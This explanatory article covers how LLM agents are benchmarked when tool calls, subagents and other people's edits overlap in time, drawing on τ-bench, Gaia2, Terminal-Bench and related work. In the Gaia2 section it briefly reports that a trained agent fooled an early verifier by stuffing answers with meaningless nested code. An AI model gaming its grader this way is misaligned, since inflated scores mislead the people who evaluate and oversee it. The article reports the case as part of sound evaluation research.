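# Evaluating LLM agents in concurrent, multi-tool and asynchronous settings

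## What does it mean for an agent to run concurrently?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop that lets it call tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a file editor, and read what they return. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and make bookings. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. In most benchmarks, the agent and its environment (the apps, files and data its tools act on) take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns a result, and nothing else happens until the agent acts again. In deployment, activities often overlap. A search may still be running when the agent moves on, a helper agent may report back while the agent is doing something else, or a colleague may edit the document the agent is editing. Activities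 that overlap in time are called concurrent, and programmers have long known that software designed to work one step at a time can fail when steps overlap.

### The agent loop

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, and it can only request a tool, not run it. A separate program, the scaffold, keeps the conversation history, passes it to the model, executes the model's tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments in a format the scaffold can parse.

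OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes one pass through the loop. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools with the arguments each one takes. The model reasons about the request and replies with a call, such as a search for flights to Lisbon on Thursday. The scaffold runs the search and sends back the whole conversation so far plus the result, with an identifier that matches the result to its call. The model then either calls another tool or answers the user.

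Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, summarize the agent's cycle as "read, think, reply or call tools, repeat". In this cycle, the model receives no new input while it generates text, and it generates nothing while a tool runs. Neither limitation matters if the environment doesn't change in the meantime.

In a test, another program, the harness, sets up the task and the environment, runs the agent and scores it. It usually scores the state of the environment rather than the agent's closing message. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Many developers also call the scaffold a "harness", while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes an "agent harness (or scaffold)" from an "evaluation harness".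 The distinction matters here because the scaffold determines when a result reaches the model, while the harness determines what else happens in the meantime.

### One trip on two timelines

Suppose a user asks an assistant to get her to Thursday's meeting in Lisbon, find a hotel for the night, spend no more than €400 in total and put the trip in the team calendar.

In a sequential test, the agent might first read the calendar and find the meeting at 15:00. It then searches for flights and finds one that lands at 13:10 for €210, and searches for hotels and finds a room for €180. The total is €390, so the agent books the flight and the room, writes the calendar entry and reports to the user. The run takes six tool calls and a closing message. The environment doesn't change between calls, so the fare is still €210 whether the model takes two seconds or two minutes to decide.

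In a concurrent version of the same task, the clock runs while the agent works, other people are working at the same time, and the main agent delegates part of the task to a second agent, called a subagent.

| Clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The agent requests the calendar, a flight search and a hotel search |
| 9:00:03 | The calendar shows the meeting at 15:00, and the flight search finds the 13:10 arrival for €210. The hotel search is still running |
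| 9:00:04 | The agent starts a subagent to plan the way from the airport, then reasons about the flights |
| 9:00:20 | A colleague moves the meeting to 12:00 |
| 9:00:40 | The agent books the flight that lands at 13:10 |
| 9:00:55 | The hotel search returns, and the cheapest room costs €230 |
| 9:01:10 | The subagent reports a train that reaches the office at 14:15, in good time for 15:00 |

The traveller will land seventy minutes after her meeting has started, and the trip is €40 over budget. The agent picked a sensible flight for the meeting time it had read, but that time changed before the agent acted on it. Information that has gone out of date in this way is called stale. In the sequential run, the agent implicitly had sole use of the calendar. It also had every price before it paid for anything, because each result returned before the next step. In the concurrent run, it spent more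 than half the budget with one price missing. The subagent's report arrives last but rests on the oldest facts, so order of arrival is a poor guide to what is current.

A more careful agent could have waited for the hotel search and read the calendar again just before paying. But the fare may rise during the wait, and although a second reading leaves less time for an unnoticed change, the colleague can still move the meeting between that reading and the payment.

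Activities are concurrent if they are in progress over the same period, even if they never run at the same instant. An agent that alternates between two open errands runs both concurrently, although the model writes only one piece of text at a time. A call or message is asynchronous if its sender keeps working while waiting for the answer. If a scaffold runs three searches side by side and makes the model wait until the slowest one finishes, the searches are concurrent but the model's request is not asynchronous. An interleaving is one order in which the steps of concurrent activities can take place. The table shows one interleaving; in another, the colleague moves the meeting at 8:59 and the agent books an earlier flight.

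A race condition is a fault that appears or not depending on the interleaving. The term "data race" is narrower. *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Bindal, Bansal and Lal, 2012) uses the term for two or more threads (strands of execution within one program) that access the same variable at once without proper synchronization, where at least one of them writes. The Lisbon trip involved no data race, because the calendar handled each reading and each change correctly. The problem was the half-minute gap between the agent's reading and its booking.

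### Where the overlap comes from

Agents run into concurrency from five sources, and each makes a different demand on them.

In the mildest form of concurrency, a model makes several tool calls in one turn. OpenAI advises developers to assume that a reply will contain more than one call. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* leaves the order of execution to the developer, whose scaffold may run the calls at the same time, one after another or in some mixture. Independent calls that only read data can usually run at the same time safely, but calls that change something or share state may have to run in sequence. For example, if an agent asks in one turn to cancel one room in a full hotel and book another there, the booking succeeds only if the cancellation goes first. The scaffold returns all the results together, so the model receives nothing while the calls are running.

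When results can arrive late, the model can also act while a call is still open. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) credits Gim and colleagues (2024) with a system in which the model keeps issuing calls while earlier ones execute. In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one task needs the calls f1, f3 and f5 in that order, and an unrelated task needs f2 and then f4. The agent calls f1, and the environment replies that the result is not available yet. The agent may wait or switch to f2, but it must not call f3 until it has the result of f1. Coding tools in use today already work like this. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes shell commands that run in the background without blocking the conversation.

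An environment can also change by itself, even when the agent has no call open. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with messages, a calendar, a cab service and other apps. Events occur whether or not the agent acts, and the clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. In another, it has to change a calendar entry if a friend replies with a different time. An agent that monitors a computer system is always in this situation, because new log entries keep arriving while it reasons about earlier ones.

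Subagents that report back resemble slow tools, but their reports are harder to use. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a subagent starts without the history of the main conversation, works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and returns only its result. That result is the subagent's judgement of how things stood when it looked. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software repair in which subagent A reports that the tests pass, and subagent B's cleanup then changes the code. A's report no longer applies to the current code, but no message marks it as outdated. A report can also be incomplete, duplicate another report or contradict one, and the main agent has to work out which of these problems it faces.

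Independent agents and people who change the same data are the hardest source to control, because nobody in particular is responsible for making their work fit together. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents in one project. Agent A reads a file and starts to write code that uses a function from it. Meanwhile, agent B renames the function. A then saves its code with the old name, and the program breaks, although each agent did its own job properly. If both had rewritten the same file, one could have erased the other's changes without either noticing, which database designers call a lost update. Separate working copies, which Claude Code offers for parallel sessions, prevent such collisions during the work, but the copies must eventually be merged. Users belong to this group too. Yakushev and colleagues point to coding tools that let the user "steer"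 an agent with new input while it is still reasoning, so even the task can change while the agent is working.

Slow reasoning makes most of this worse. Yang and colleagues argue that inference takes seconds to minutes while a tool action takes milliseconds, so other agents have ample time to change things between one agent's reading and its writing. Shi and colleagues start from the seemingly opposite premise that tools are slow enough to leave the agent with idle time worth using. Both can be right, since saving a file is quick but a test suite or a subagent may take longer than the model's own reasoning. In either case, the gap between reading and acting is far longer than in ordinary software.

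Any of the five kinds of overlap can occur without the others. A lone agent can have a slow search, and two coding agents can break each other's code even when every call returns immediately. Deployments mix them, as the Lisbon trip did, but tests usually isolate one, because when a run with several kinds of overlap fails, it is hard to tell which of them caused the failure. Froger and colleagues tried scenarios that combined three or more of the abilities they wanted to measure, but dropped them because they were unnatural and gave no clear signal. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, isolate the effect of parallel coding even more strictly by running the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the combination, and counting only the failures that the combination introduces. The drawback of isolating one kind of overlap is that the results may not apply to the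 others, since good handling of late search results is no evidence that an agent will notice a colleague's edit.

### How many orders there are

Even small tasks can interleave in more ways than most evaluators would want to test. The two tasks in the *AsyncTool* example have three calls and two calls. The order within each task is fixed, so an interleaving depends only on which two of the five positions hold the shorter task's calls, which gives 10 possibilities. Two tasks of five steps each have 252 possible interleavings.

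Bindal and colleagues give the general formula for *n* activities of *k* steps each:

(nk)! / (k!)ⁿ

The numerator is the number of ways to order all *nk* steps, and dividing by the denominator leaves only the orderings that keep each activity's own steps in sequence. For three activities of ten steps each, the formula gives 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.55 trillion. Testing them all at one run per second would take about 176,000 years.

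For agents, this figure is too high in one respect because most interleavings lead to the same result. The order of two steps matters only if they touch the same data and at least one of them changes it. The hotel search could run before or after the agent read the calendar without affecting the trip. The outcome depended only on which of three times the colleague moved the meeting, which were before the agent read the calendar, between the reading and the booking, or after the booking. The figure is also too low in another respect, because the formula treats each list of steps as fixed. An agent chooses its next step based on what it has read so far, so a different order can produce different steps. Where a deadline applies, the length of a delay also matters.

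Running a test more often does not by itself cover more of these cases. *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)* (2024), a work on monitoring concurrent software, argues that the choice of interleavings matters, not the size of the test load. *Taming the Concurrency* (2014) warns that if nobody chooses the interleavings, a test may always pass on the developer's machine and always fail on the user's. Anthropic rightly recommends running several trials per agent task, because a model's output varies from run to run. But in a sequential harness every trial has the same timing, with each result back before the next step and nobody else changing the data. More trials make the estimate for that timing more precise, but don't show how the agent performs under any other.

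A sequential test samples only one order of events, with no delays. Its score could still be a fair guide to performance in other orders, because every interleaving requires the agent to pick the right tool and fill in the arguments correctly. An agent that can't do this when results return immediately is unlikely to do better when they arrive late. But a sequential test never requires the agent to notice that information is out of date or to wait for a step's input before starting it. Two agents with the same sequential score may differ widely in these habits, so it is unclear how well the score predicts performance in the orders the test left out.

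## How do turn-by-turn tests of agents with many tools work?

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released a benchmark called τ-bench in 2024 and has extended it several times. In most versions, an agent chats with a simulated customer and uses its tools to look up and change records. The harness then checks whether the right records have changed.

### One task from database to score

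*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes one of its retail tasks in full. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change data, and a written policy on what it may do for customers. Every run starts from the same database, which includes an order from a customer named Mei Davis for a $54.04 water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair.

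A second language model plays the customer, Mei Davis, following instructions that the agent never sees. Mei wants to return the bottle and exchange the bed and the chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The simulated customer sees the conversation but none of the agent's tool calls.

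The agent can find her account from her name and postcode, read the order and look up the cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. Returning the bottle gets her $54.04 back, while the exchange would save her $41.64. The agent should tell her both figures, get her consent and file the return. The customer model ends the conversation when it has nothing more to ask, and the harness starts scoring.

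The harness runs two checks, each scored 0 or 1, and multiplies the scores. The first compares the final database with the one that the correct return would produce. The second checks whether the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent scores zero if it files the right return but never mentions the $41.64, or if it exchanges the chair first, because no return can be filed on the order after that. The wording of the conversation and the number of lookups don't affect the score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the checks miss some faults, such as filing the return without asking the customer, which breaks the policy but still scores 1.

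This kind of scoring works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. To ensure this, the designers ran each task, read the transcripts and rewrote the customer's instructions until no ambiguity remained, with more than 40 trials for each retail task. Adding a second customer would undo much of this work, because if both customers wanted the last office chair in stock, there would be two correct final databases, depending on who asked first.

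In a later version, *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) let the simulated customer change things too. They added a telecom domain in which the customer has a phone and 30 tools for reading and changing its settings, and they built the tasks from small faults. For each fault, one function causes it (switch on airplane mode), another repairs it (switch airplane mode off) and a third checks the final state (is the phone connected?). Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program applies the repairs and runs the checks to confirm that each task is solvable and that it stays unsolved until every repair is in place.

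The agent can't see the customer's phone, so it has to ask her what the status bar shows and talk her through the repair. Both of them can change the test environment, but under the rules "Only one player acts per turn", so the customer never switches airplane mode back on while the agent is looking up her contract.

### Tests for coding and terminal work

In SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark with no customer, the agent receives a code repository and a report of a problem in it, then submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). *SWE-bench Verified*, a selection of 500 of these tasks, allows one patch per task. According to *TRACE* (2026), a task counts as solved only if the patch applies cleanly and passes all of the harness's hidden tests. Nothing else the agent does in its workspace affects the score.

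Terminal-Bench gives the agent a task to complete on a command line. Each trial ends in a pass, a fail or an error. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4% of trials and Claude Fable 5 passed 33.8%. Unlike τ-bench, Terminal-Bench stops a trial when a time limit is reached. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page describes Terminal-Bench 4.0 as having "recalibrated compute and time allowances". A slow model can run out of time, and so can a fast one on an overloaded test machine. The limit makes speed matter, but the test still isn't concurrent, because the files change only when the agent, or a program it left running, changes them.

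### What the harness holds fixed

Time doesn't pass in τ-bench. Yao and colleagues limited the agent to 30 actions per task, counting both tool calls and messages, but set no time limit. They left out methods that make the model compare many plans before acting because these might be too slow for a waiting customer, although the benchmark's scoring would not have penalized the delay.

A spoken version of the benchmark gives some idea of how much it helps agents to have this time to think without penalty. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ran 278 tasks from the retail, airline and telecom domains as phone calls, in which both sides can talk at once and a long silence is a fault. They divided each call into 200-millisecond steps of simulated time, so the model playing the customer could take as long as it needed without holding up the call. GPT-5 with reasoning solved 85%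 of the tasks by text. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI solved 31–51% over a clean line with no interruptions, and 26–38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

Time pressure can't explain the whole gap, because the voice agents are different models and can mishear a name or an email address. Text models that don't reason before they answer are a fairer comparison. They score about 54%, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement, which is close to the best voice agent with clean audio. Much of text agents' lead therefore seems to come from reasoning, since in a sequential test the conversation waits while they reason.

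The harness also fixes the order of events. Every tool in τ-bench is a deterministic function of the database and the tool's arguments, and the database doesn't change between calls. Customers can change their minds partway through, which makes some of what the agent has heard out of date, but they say so in a message on their own turn, while the agent is waiting for their reply.

Only the agent writes to the data, except in the telecom tasks, where the phone owner can too. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a newer member of the family, the agent builds a customer-service agent for a simulated client. Even *τ^τ-Bench* keeps the client's requirements fixed and leaves changing requirements to future work.

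Designers have good reasons to keep test conditions fixed. *T1-Bench* (2026), another customer-service benchmark, credits its fixed data and working tools with making its evaluation reproducible and fine-grained. Fixed conditions also make grading cheap, because a program can compare two databases without a person judging the conversation. Barres and colleagues put the cost of running every task in their three domains once, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and user, at about $40.

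The third reason is that failures are easier to explain. Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without the customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of the phone. Success was 18% lower with the customer than without for GPT-4.1, and 25% lower for o4-mini. Because the faults and tools were the same in both versions, the researchers could attribute the drop to having to communicate with someone who shares control.

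Even in turn-by-turn tests, it is hard to find the cause of a failure. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed τ-bench retail runs by GPT-4o and traced four to mistakes in the customer's instructions and 36 to the agent. Later audits found more problems with the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made an error in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones, and that an error made the task unsolvable in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones. In the telecom domain, where the phone's settings limit what the customer can do, the customer made an error in 16% of conversations and made the task unsolvable in 6%. If a late result or another person's edit could also have caused a failure, reviewers would have had another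 possible cause to check in every transcript.

### One attempt and every attempt

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt, averaged over attempts. A company that serves thousands of customers also needs to know whether the agent succeeds every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of *k* independent attempts. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits problems where someone can check the answers and keep a good one.

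If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. With *k* = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n.

Suppose two agents each attempt two tasks four times.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass@2 |
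|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 17% | 83% |

Four attempts form six pairs. On each task, one of agent B's pairs consists of two successes, so its pass^2 is 1/6, and one consists of two failures, so its pass@2 is 5/6. The agents have the same pass@1, but a company could give agent A all the work of the first kind and none of the second, while agent B is unreliable at both.

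On the retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of solving every task, it would have solved a task eight times in a row only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). The actual figure is much higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly always and others rarely, so its record is a mixture of agents A and B.

Yao and colleagues state that the customer's instructions and the database's behaviour are the same in every attempt, and only the sampling of the two models' messages differs. They set the agent's temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the choice of words) to 0 and the customer's to 1, so most of the variation came from the customer's phrasing. A high pass^k shows that an agent copes with many ways of phrasing the same request.

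Pass^k repeats a sequential test, so it doesn't measure how an agent handles timing. If *p* is the agent's chance of solving a task when every result returns before the next step, pass^k estimates the average of *p*ᵏ over the tasks. When results arrive late or data changes during the task, *p* is different. For example, an agent that always reads the calendar once, at the start, and then books a flight to Lisbon can succeed in all eight runs of a sequential test. If a colleague moves the meeting after the agent has read the calendar, the same habit can make it fail every time. Those failures would not lower the agent's pass^8, because the harness never creates that situation.

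### Choosing among many tools

The retail domain's 15 tools are few by current standards. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), also called Toolathlon, spreads 108 tasks over 32 applications. Many tasks involve more than one application, and the instructions are deliberately vague, as a real user's often are. The harness puts the applications into a prepared starting state and uses a program to check the outcome. Claude 4 Sonnet needed an average of 26.8 turns of tool calls per task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best score in 2025, 38.6%. All the models were weak at handling a long history and keeping track of errors in their own calls.

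Sierra made tools harder to find in another way. In its banking domain, described in its *τ-knowledge* post, some tools appear only in a set of 698 internal documents. A task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls on average, with a maximum of 33. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. Giving the agent the right documents raised the best pass^1 only to about 40%, so searching was just part of the problem. GPT-5.5 later reached a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. In the most recent results, from independent runs by Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3%, Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%. Some of the rise since GPT-5.5 may reflect differences in how the two companies run the test.

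Sierra reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the older retail, airline and telecom domains, but that doesn't mean they have mastered the tools in those domains. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) noticed that benchmark authors usually invent a story first and then work out which tools it needs, so the same combinations recur. They started with the tool sequences instead. A simple statistical model proposed thousands of sequences, learning from a language model's judgments which ones were plausible. A clustering program picked a varied selection, and a language model wrote a customer and a database to fit each sequence. As evidence that each task was solvable, an agent had to solve it with the help of a scrambled, partly blanked-out copy of the solution. Finally, they made the tasks harder by making the customers vaguer and adding decoy records, such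 as a fully booked flight on the right route.

The new tasks use the same three domains but more than twice as many distinct tool combinations. Gemini 3 Flash, which had scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the old tasks, scored between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. The new combinations are presumably not the only cause of the fall, since the new tasks also added ambiguity and decoys. Still, the results show that a high score on a sequential benchmark may not carry over even to other sequential tasks with the same tools.

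None of this difficulty comes from overlapping calls. Keren and colleagues define coverage by ordered lists of tool names, which can represent the order of one agent's calls but not two calls in progress at once. They mention stale information as one way to make a task harder, but it is part of the starting state, and the agent can find it by looking carefully. The number of tools and the amount of overlap can vary independently. An agent can use 32 applications with only one call open at a time, and it can run into problems with just two tools if one of them is slow.

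Habits that work well with a large, static set of tools may be bad elsewhere. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 solved more banking tasks than GPT-5.2 while making 9.1 searches per task instead of 19.4. The strongest agents in its tests search again when the customer brings up something new. If only the agent can change the database, it gains nothing by rereading a record it hasn't changed, so a developer who tunes an agent on such a test has no reason to keep the second reading. But for the Lisbon trip, checking the calendar again just before paying was the best protection available.

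### Several calls in one turn

Some benchmarks test whether a model can request several tool calls in one reply, which they call "parallel" calling. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has a category for it. The model gets one request that needs several calls, such as the weather in two cities, and should issue them all at once. The checker compares each call's function name and arguments with a list of accepted answers. The calls may come in any order, but a missing or wrong call fails the whole item. The comparison uses only the text of the reply, so it measures whether the model recognized that several calls were needed and wrote them correctly. It doesn't account for how long each tool would take or what else might happen in the meantime.

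When the tools do run, a scaffold that returns all the results together makes the batch work like one large tool call for the model. The model can't act on the first result while the third is pending or cancel a call that has become pointless. If the calls are independent and nobody else is changing the data, running them in parallel gives the same results as running them one after another, only faster. So a test can use parallel calls in every task and still be sequential. The time saved matters when the test runs on a clock, and Froger and colleagues compare single and parallel calling under that condition in Gaia2. TPS-Bench tests how well agents schedule their calls.

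In a live environment, waiting for the whole batch can even leave the model with outdated results. In the Lisbon example, the calendar call returned after 3 seconds and the hotel search after 55, and the colleague moved the meeting at 20 seconds. A scaffold that waits for the batch would show the model the calendar result only at 55 seconds, when the meeting time had already been wrong for 35 seconds. Running the same calls one at a time, with the calendar last, would have taken slightly longer but returned the right time.

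Scaffold developers disagree about whether a batch of tool calls should run sequentially or concurrently by default. OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, runs one tool at a time by default, according to its *Parallel Tool Execution* guide. Developers can raise this limit, and the guide suggests doing so for reading several files or delegating to several subagents. But it marks the feature as experimental and warns of race conditions between tools that share data, and of deadlocks, in which each tool waits for something another holds. Strands Agents, another toolkit, runs tools concurrently by default in its TypeScript version, according to its *ToolExecutorStrategy* page. Each tool's own events stay in order, but events from different tools may interleave. If the user cancels, the batch stops promptly only if every running tool responds to the cancellation signal.

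Whether tools run one at a time or together can change the outcome of the same model reply. Suppose a coding agent asks in one turn to correct a file and run the tests. If the tools run in the order requested, each waiting for the last to finish, the tests check the corrected file. If they start together, the tests may read the file before the correction is saved and report a failure that the correction fixes. An evaluator who moves an agent from OpenHands to Strands and keeps both defaults therefore changes the order of events as well as the scaffold, and either could cause a drop in the score.

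## What happens when the clock runs while the agent thinks?

In Gaia2, the smartphone benchmark, an agent's thinking takes up time on a simulated clock. The benchmark runs on Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE) platform. Researchers can switch this thinking delay off and score the same agent on the same tasks with and without it.

### How the simulated phone works

*ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes an environment as a collection of apps. Each app keeps its own data and offers tools, some of which only read the data while others change it. Everything that happens, whether the agent sends an email or a friend replies, is an event with a timestamp. Scenario designers schedule events at a fixed time or at a set delay after another event, and link them in a dependency graph. An event can occur only after every event it depends on. For example, a friend's reply might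 be scheduled for one minute after the agent messages her, so she never replies if the agent doesn't write. An event can also depend on a condition. For example, a cab cancellation might happen only if the agent has booked a cab.

The agent can learn of an event by opening the app, or ARE can notify it. By default, Froger and colleagues have ARE notify the agent of new emails and messages, cancelled orders and rides, and calendar events that other people add or delete. New products in the shop trigger no notification. In one of their example tasks, the user wants a pair of red running shoes as soon as the shop has them in size 6, so the agent has to keep checking the shop.

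The scaffold collects notifications in a queue and shows them to the model just before its next step. In the Lisbon example, ARE would have queued a notification when the colleague moved the meeting, but the model was still reasoning about flights and would have seen it only after booking one.

A turn starts when the agent receives an instruction or a notification and ends when it reports to the user. The clock runs during a turn and stops between turns. If the agent calls a tool to wait, the simulation jumps from one scheduled event to the next, so a scenario that covers hours can finish in minutes. A benchmark can simulate dates without counting the time an agent spends thinking. *ARE* gives the example of VendingBench, another agent benchmark, where time advances only when the agent acts, and new events, such as customers' purchases, arrive in one batch each simulated morning.

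Model providers sometimes have outages, or refuse requests from customers who send too many (a rate limit). If the clock ran during these interruptions, the agent would lose time for reasons unrelated to its thinking. Froger and colleagues therefore stop the clock while they wait for the model's response, then move it forward to account for the generation time, so slow generation uses up simulated time but outages don't.

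### How Gaia2 scores a run

Gaia2's phone has 12 apps with 101 tools. Annotators wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five abilities:

- Search scenarios ask for a fact that the agent has to piece together from several apps.
- Execution scenarios need a chain of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.
- Ambiguity scenarios contain a contradiction or a gap that the agent should report.
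- Adaptability scenarios include a consequence of the agent's own action, such as a reply that changes the plan.
- Time scenarios require an action at the right moment.

Another 320 scenarios bring the total to 1,120. They reuse some of the first 800, either adding random tool errors and irrelevant events or replacing the apps with other agents.

τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one. Gaia2's verifier instead compares every state-changing action with a reference solution, and lets the agent read as much as it likes. It first checks that the agent used the same state-changing tools the same number of times. It then tries to match each action in the reference solution with one of the agent's, and checks its content, order and timing.

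The verifier checks content by requiring an exact match for fields such as an email's identifier and using a language model to judge free text. It checks order by requiring each action to come after the actions it depends on, while independent actions can come in any order. It checks timing by accepting an action from 5 seconds before it is due until 25 seconds after. If the agent should act "immediately", the annotators set the due time two seconds after the trigger, so the agent has 27 seconds from the trigger to notice it, decide what to do and act.

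This is stricter than comparing final states. An agent that puts a calendar entry in the wrong place and then corrects it would pass a final-state check but fails here. An agent that sends the right message through the wrong messaging app also fails, so each scenario must have only one correct set of changes.

Froger and colleagues compared the verifier with human labels on 450 runs and found that it agreed with them 98% of the time. A language model that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt agreed 72% of the time. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B, so the improvement came from splitting the judgement into small checks. The single-prompt method was too lenient, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were real successes, compared with 99% for the verifier. When the researchers used an early version of the verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to fool it by filling answers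 with meaningless nested code, which overwhelmed the component that judges free text. They added a check on the style of messages to stop this.

### The same tasks with and without the delay

Some Time scenarios require the agent to act on a schedule, such as deleting new emails once a minute for four minutes. Others require it to respond to an event, such as deleting any email that mentions Black Friday as soon as it arrives. Froger and colleagues ran these scenarios in the default mode, where the clock runs while the model generates text, and in an "instant" mode, where generation takes no simulated time.

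GPT-5 with high reasoning solved 34.4% of the Time scenarios in instant mode and 0.0% in default mode. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 26.7% to 8.1%. The scenarios, tools and verifier were the same in both modes, so the researchers could attribute the drop to the delay. This comparison is stronger evidence about the effect of delay than the gap between text and voice agents in τ-Voice, where the models and the form of input also differed.

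The delay also changed which of the two models did better. GPT-5 did better in instant mode, but no model in the study scored lower than GPT-5 (high) once the clock ran. A developer who tested the two only in instant mode would therefore pick the weaker one for timed work.

GPT-5's score also depended on how much it reasoned. Developers can set its reasoning effort, and more of it helped on the Execution scenarios but hurt on the Time scenarios:

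| GPT-5 reasoning effort | Execution | Time (default mode) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The Time scores correspond to only about 25, 11 and 0 successes in 480 runs (160 scenarios, run three times each). The decline from minimal to high is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard errors are one percentage point or less.

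The 27-second limit may explain why more reasoning hurts. An agent that takes one 15-second step to read an email and another to act on it needs 30 seconds, which is too long. Delay also gives information more time to go out of date. With instant generation, the Lisbon agent would have booked at 9:00:04, when the meeting time it had read was still correct.

Even in instant mode, GPT-5 (high) failed about two-thirds of the Time scenarios. Those failures must have causes other than slow responses, such as failing to check again or misreading the schedule, and a faster model would not necessarily avoid them. Weaker models gained only modestly from instant mode because the tasks were hard for them anyway.

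### Is it the model, the provider or the scaffold?

A timed score depends on the provider's hardware as well as the model. Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to decide on an action. If the provider generates 100 tokens per second, the model takes 30 seconds and misses the 27-second limit, but at 150 tokens per second the same model takes 20 seconds and can meet it. The provider's speed may also vary with the number of other customers, so a timed score describes a model as served by one provider during one period.

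Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to deploy an agent needs to know how the whole system performs, including the provider's speed, but a researcher studying whether a model can plan around deadlines can learn more from the instant score. Publishing both scores, as Froger and colleagues did, lets readers see how much of a model's weakness comes from delay.

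The scaffold could also have lowered the scores, because it allowed only one tool call per step. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully handle some Time scenarios, which require several actions within a short period. They therefore tested a scaffold that lets the model request several calls at once, using the Execution and Time scenarios. They ran it with Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 at minimal and low effort, but not with GPT-5 (high), which had lost the most from the delay.

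Parallel calling saved GPT-5 (low) an average of 435 seconds and about 5,100 tokens per Execution scenario, and 207 seconds and about 4,400 tokens per Time scenario. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 (minimal) also saved time and tokens in Execution scenarios. In Time scenarios, however, every configuration except GPT-5 (low) used slightly more tokens, and GPT-5 (minimal) took longer.

The Time scores barely changed:

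| Time scenarios (default mode) | One call per step | Parallel calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 (low) | 2.3% | 1.0% |

Froger and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the models' abilities rather than the scaffold, because scores with parallel calls were still far below those in instant mode. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that parallel calls alone don't solve the problem. A model that makes several calls per step still has to think before each step, and the instant-mode scores show how much that thinking time lowers performance. Parallel calls also don't let the model receive a notification while it is generating text.

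The scaffold in the main evaluation also discarded the model's reasoning after each step. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which can interleave reasoning with tool calls. A model that loses its earlier reasoning may have to repeat it while the clock runs.

Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should respond quickly to routine events and reason at length only when a task needs it. That would help only if the agent could tell quickly which events need more thought.

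### Results with newer models

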